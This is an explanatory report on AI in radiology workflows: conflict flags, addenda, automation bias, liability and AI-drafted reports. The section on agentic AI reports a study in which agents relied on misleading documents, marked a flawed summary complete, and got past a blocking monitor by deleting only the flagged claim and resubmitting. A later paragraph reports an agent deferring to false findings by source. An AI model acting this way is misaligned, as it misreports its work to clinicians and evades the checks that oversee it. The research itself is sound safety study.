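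| Urgency | Answer within two working days | Separates this flag from a brain haemorrhage |
| Who must answer | The abdominal radiologist on duty, then the head of the section | Stops everyone assuming that someone else will do it |

The model's track record is more useful than its confidence, which can be badly calibrated. The hospital should also set the urgency itself for each type of finding, because a possible brain haemorrhage needs a faster answer than a small liver lesion, even if the model is less sure of the haemorrhage.

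The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It encourages manufacturers to disclose which images or text a model used and, where regulation allows, how uncertain its output is. It also asks them to show when a model has rejected a scan and why. Without that notice, radiologists could take the absence of a flag as agreement when the AI never analysed the images. In Britain, a consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists would have vendors attach a declaration of the algorithm's limitations to every analytic report.

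### Silent corrections and one-sided answers

Silent corrections can be wrong, and even a correct one won't reach a surgeon who has already read the old version. Answering from only the scan or only the report also hides the conflict. If a clinic asks whether the woman has a liver lesion and the assistant answers "no", the clinic has no reason to suspect that the scan and the report disagree.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle documents that disagree. Six agents used invented patient records to summarise who knew about a finding, prepare notes for cancer meetings and update follow-up lists. For 43 of the 48 scenarios, the researchers made a second version with one plausible but misleading document, such as an old report from another hospital.

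Without safeguards, the agents made a serious error in 14.9% of cases with accurate records and 25.0% of cases with a misleading document. Across all the tests, they opened the misleading document in 83% of cases, and did so equally often whether or not they then made a serious error. More than half of the false statements they wrote in these cases cited it as the source.

In one scenario, an outside letter put a collapsed lung on the opposite side from the hospital's own report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the letter, wrote its summary and marked the task as complete, which counted as a serious error. With safeguards on, another agent, MiniMax M3, asked for clarification and avoided a serious error.

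The safeguards were fixed rules and a second language model that could block an entry before it reached the record. Together they reduced serious errors from 19.4% to 13.2% of all cases. But a serious error remained in 24% of the cases where they correctly blocked an entry. Sometimes the agent had deleted only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source, requiring uncertainty to be stated explicitly, and having a person confirm the entry before the agent closes the task. The records were artificial and contained no images, so the percentages do not apply to real hospitals.

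### Before or after signing

A flag that arrives before the radiologist signs can prevent a wrong report from leaving the department. The images are still open, and nobody has acted on the report. But a radiologist who sees the AI's result too early may adopt it, and the hospital then loses an independent reading.

Flagging a conflict after the report is signed preserves that independence, but the correction may come too late. The woman's surgeon would probably have read the report and operated within hours. In the LiON liver trial, the AI results were ready for review only the next day, which is soon enough for a small liver lesion but not for a brain haemorrhage.

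A sensible compromise is to run the comparison after the radiologist has finished the report but before signing it. By then the radiologist has read the scan without the AI's input, and can still correct the text without an addendum. The AI must finish its analysis by that point. Checks after signing would still be a useful backup, for instance when a radiologist never opens the AI's result.

### How a correction reaches the treating doctor

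An addendum in the radiology system does not help if the treating doctor has already read the report and moved on. In its guidance on communicating findings, the American College of Radiology lists a significant discrepancy discovered after the final report among the situations that may call for more than routine reporting. For the woman's lesion, the process might look like this:

1. A radiologist opens the flagged slices and confirms the lesion.
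2. The radiologist adds a dated addendum that describes it and recommends an ultrasound. The original text stays in place, so anyone can see what the surgeon read.
3. The radiologist phones the surgeon, or sends a message that the surgeon has to acknowledge.
4. The radiologist records the time, the method and the name of the person who received the news.
5. The surgeon and the radiologist agree who will arrange the ultrasound, and they inform the family doctor.

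The College's guidance covers the phone call, the acknowledgement and the record. If the radiologist cannot reach the doctor quickly, telling the patient directly may be appropriate, depending on the finding. Copies of the old conclusion, such as those in doctors' notes or an AI summary of the record, also need the addendum.

The Royal College of Radiologists has an audit standard for significant disagreements found at meetings of specialist teams. The target is for hospitals to record every such disagreement as an addendum or comment, or to record that they passed it on. Scans often move between hospitals, and if the scan came from elsewhere, the original reporter should be told of the disagreement so that the other hospital can correct its own copy.

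If the radiologist decides the flag is wrong, the report stays as it is. It is still worth recording the reason, such as "known cyst, unchanged since 2022", so the same flag does not return after the next scan.

### When the assistant has not seen the whole scan

Patients view nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, and some ask AI models for help, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). An AI model that has only the text can explain the words, but it should make clear that it has not checked the images.

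The assistant might tell the woman, "Your report describes an inflamed appendix. It does not mention your liver, so I can't tell you whether it looked normal. I have not seen your scan." A clinician needs the same information in a shorter form, with the date of the report and any addenda. If the findings and impression contradict each other, the assistant should quote both sentences and recommend that a radiologist check the images.

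If the woman's CT has 150 slices, each 3 mm thick, her lesion appears on about three of them. An assistant that receives one slice could correctly find nothing wrong with it, and she might take that as a verdict on the whole scan. The assistant should say which image it looked at and not call anything outside that image "normal". If it finds a suspicious spot, it should say where it is and suggest that her doctor ask a radiologist, because a blood vessel can look like a lesion on one slice.

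The Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards recommend a standard phrase that directs patients to the referring clinician with questions. Pacific Radiology's *Secondary Review of Radiology Imaging* (2025), the policy of a New Zealand imaging company, allows patients to request a second review, though a fee may apply unless the review reveals a material error in the original report. The company's radiologists may decline to comment on AI interpretations for legal reasons. Patients may therefore be more likely to get an answer if they ask a specific question, such as one about the liver, than if they send a copy of a chatbot's answer.

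### How radiologists respond to right and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In the best-known test of it in radiology, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results.

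| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones. The right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the drop overstates how much harm the wrong ones did compared with having no AI. A system that is wrong in 30% of cases may also be worse than anything a hospital would buy.

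A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging brain arteries on 20 scans. For scans with a false AI finding, the inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Each group probably had just three readers, so the result for the very experienced readers needs confirmation, especially since Dratsch's experts did show automation bias.

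Wrong advice may affect a doctor's recommendation as well as their rating of the image, so a hospital testing flags should measure both. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology trainees, scored the two separately. A trainee could rate an image correctly and still count as biased for following the AI's wrong advice about what to do next.

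*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their reading of a mammogram. They cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI when they changed the rating, but mainly cited trust in the AI when they changed only their confidence. This supports flags that point to a place on the image, since a score alone gives a radiologist nothing to examine.

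Labelling advice as coming from an AI may not make people more careful. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that was all written by people but sometimes labelled as AI output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice in that study made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had. The paper's own audit found that an AI agent responded differently to false findings depending on their supposed source, so an AI reviewer may need separate testing.

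Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns about both mistakes. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described in the previous section, radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight on average. This is compatible with Dratsch's result because Agarwal's radiologists estimated probabilities on chest X-rays, while Dratsch's received a ready-made rating that they could simply accept.

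An alert can also fail because nobody opens it. In *Cross-Check QA*, the AI marked 12,412 CT scans as positive, and radiologists reported only 46 of them (0.4%) as negative without opening the AI's result. But that system covered just three types of emergency, and broader systems raise more false alarms. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true detections from false ones.

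### Liability for an ignored flag

A flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use against a radiologist who dismissed the flag. To study how jurors might react, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain haemorrhage and one over a missed chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in what participants were told about AI.

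Participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who agreed with the AI than one who disagreed with it, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Learning how often the AI made mistakes also made them more lenient. This gives hospitals a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to keep the AI's track record with each flag, since a jury that knows 88 of 100 similar flags were false may be less likely to blame a radiologist for dismissing one.

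In a second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain haemorrhage. The AI correctly marked the CT as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. The two groups read versions that differed only in how the radiologist had read the scan.

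| How the radiologist read the scan | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Twice, first without the AI and then with it | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

Participants were therefore about 40% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading first without the AI. Both would happen with a system that shows its flag only after the radiologist has finished the report, if the radiologist then looks at the images again. Even so, more than half of the participants sided with the patient.

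Both experiments describe cases where the radiologist was wrong, but most flags radiologists see are false. Fear of a lawsuit could lead them to act on too many. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which burdens patients with unnecessary tests. The woman's radiologist might add "small liver lesion cannot be excluded" to a report on a normal liver just because there was a flag.

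Fear could also stop radiologists from reporting bad flags. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a European congress session on a pilot project that lets radiologists formally reject AI findings. Sergey Morozov, one of the session's leaders, said that someone should check the rejections, while some attendees worried that a recorded disagreement could count against them.

Existing guidance partly answers this question. The American College of Radiology suggests that hospitals could track how often radiologists override an AI, to identify people who need training or models that perform badly. It also asks hospitals to consider whether radiologists should report the AI's output, which some state laws may require, and whether they should report any disagreement with it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants its learning meetings to be anonymised and entirely separate from investigations. Hospitals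 could discuss dismissed flags at these meetings, but they would still need to add an addendum to any report that was wrong.

### Reports drafted by AI

Some AI systems now write a full draft from the images, which the radiologist edits and signs, and the main benefit is saved time. A university hospital in the Chicago area used drafts for plain X-rays in routine work for five months to test them. According to Physics World, the drafts saved more than 63 hours, and radiologists later added an addendum to 17 reports written with AI help and 16 written without it. A review of 800 reports also showed no difference in accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. The study was not randomised, and addenda count only the errors that someone noticed.

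The quality of AI drafts depends heavily on the type of scan. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of AI drafts and 3.0% of the original reports. The rate for AI drafts was about 50% higher, although the researchers call the quality similar. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites an independent test of an earlier model from Harrison.ai, in which reviewers accepted 65.4% of the model's drafts and 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

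CT drafts are worse. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. Most of the CT models left more significant errors than the template because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones.

Anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees, could make a radiologist less likely to look for the liver lesion if the draft omits it. The largest test so far suggests otherwise. On November 30, 2026, the Israeli company Aidoc released preliminary results for its own drafting system, First Read, from a study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed the final reports without knowing which ones involved First Read. The results below are from Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

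| Result | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancies likely to be clinically important | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancies likely to be clinically important | 3.3% | 4.8% |

That is one fewer important discrepancy for every 50 CT scans, if the scans and radiologists in the two groups were otherwise alike. Blinding stopped the reviewers from favouring either group but, as in other peer-review studies, they may have missed some of the same findings as the original radiologists.

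The totals also cannot rule out anchoring. In 1,000 CT scans, First Read would have reduced important discrepancies from 44 to 24. It might have prevented 20 and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused ten. Readers could only tell which if Aidoc published the error rate for scans on which the draft was wrong. First Read is still investigational. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays in June 2026. The designation can speed up a review but is not an approval.

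AI-drafted reports also weaken the comparison between report and scan. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 lesions and drafts the reports. If radiologists sign them unchanged and the same model checks them, it will probably miss the same ten lesions and agree with every report, so the check mainly shows whether the radiologist edited the draft. A different model with the same sensitivity would find about nine of the ten if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. In practice it would find fewer, because faint lesions are hard for every model to detect.

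Checking with a different model does not always help when the check involves only text. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced their small checking model with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, serious errors did not fall further, even though one of the two agents they tested had previously been checked by its own model. But their checker compared statements with documents it could read in full, whereas a model that cannot detect a faint lesion will not find it by checking its own work.

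Radiologists can judge a draft more easily if they know where each statement came from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes marking whether a sentence comes from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or a finding the radiologist has confirmed, and flagging unsupported claims. In a draft of the woman's report, "liver normal" might carry the label "standard text, not confirmed". A hospital could also have radiologists read a random sample of scans without the draft, which would reveal findings that were left out of the draft and that its editor also missed.
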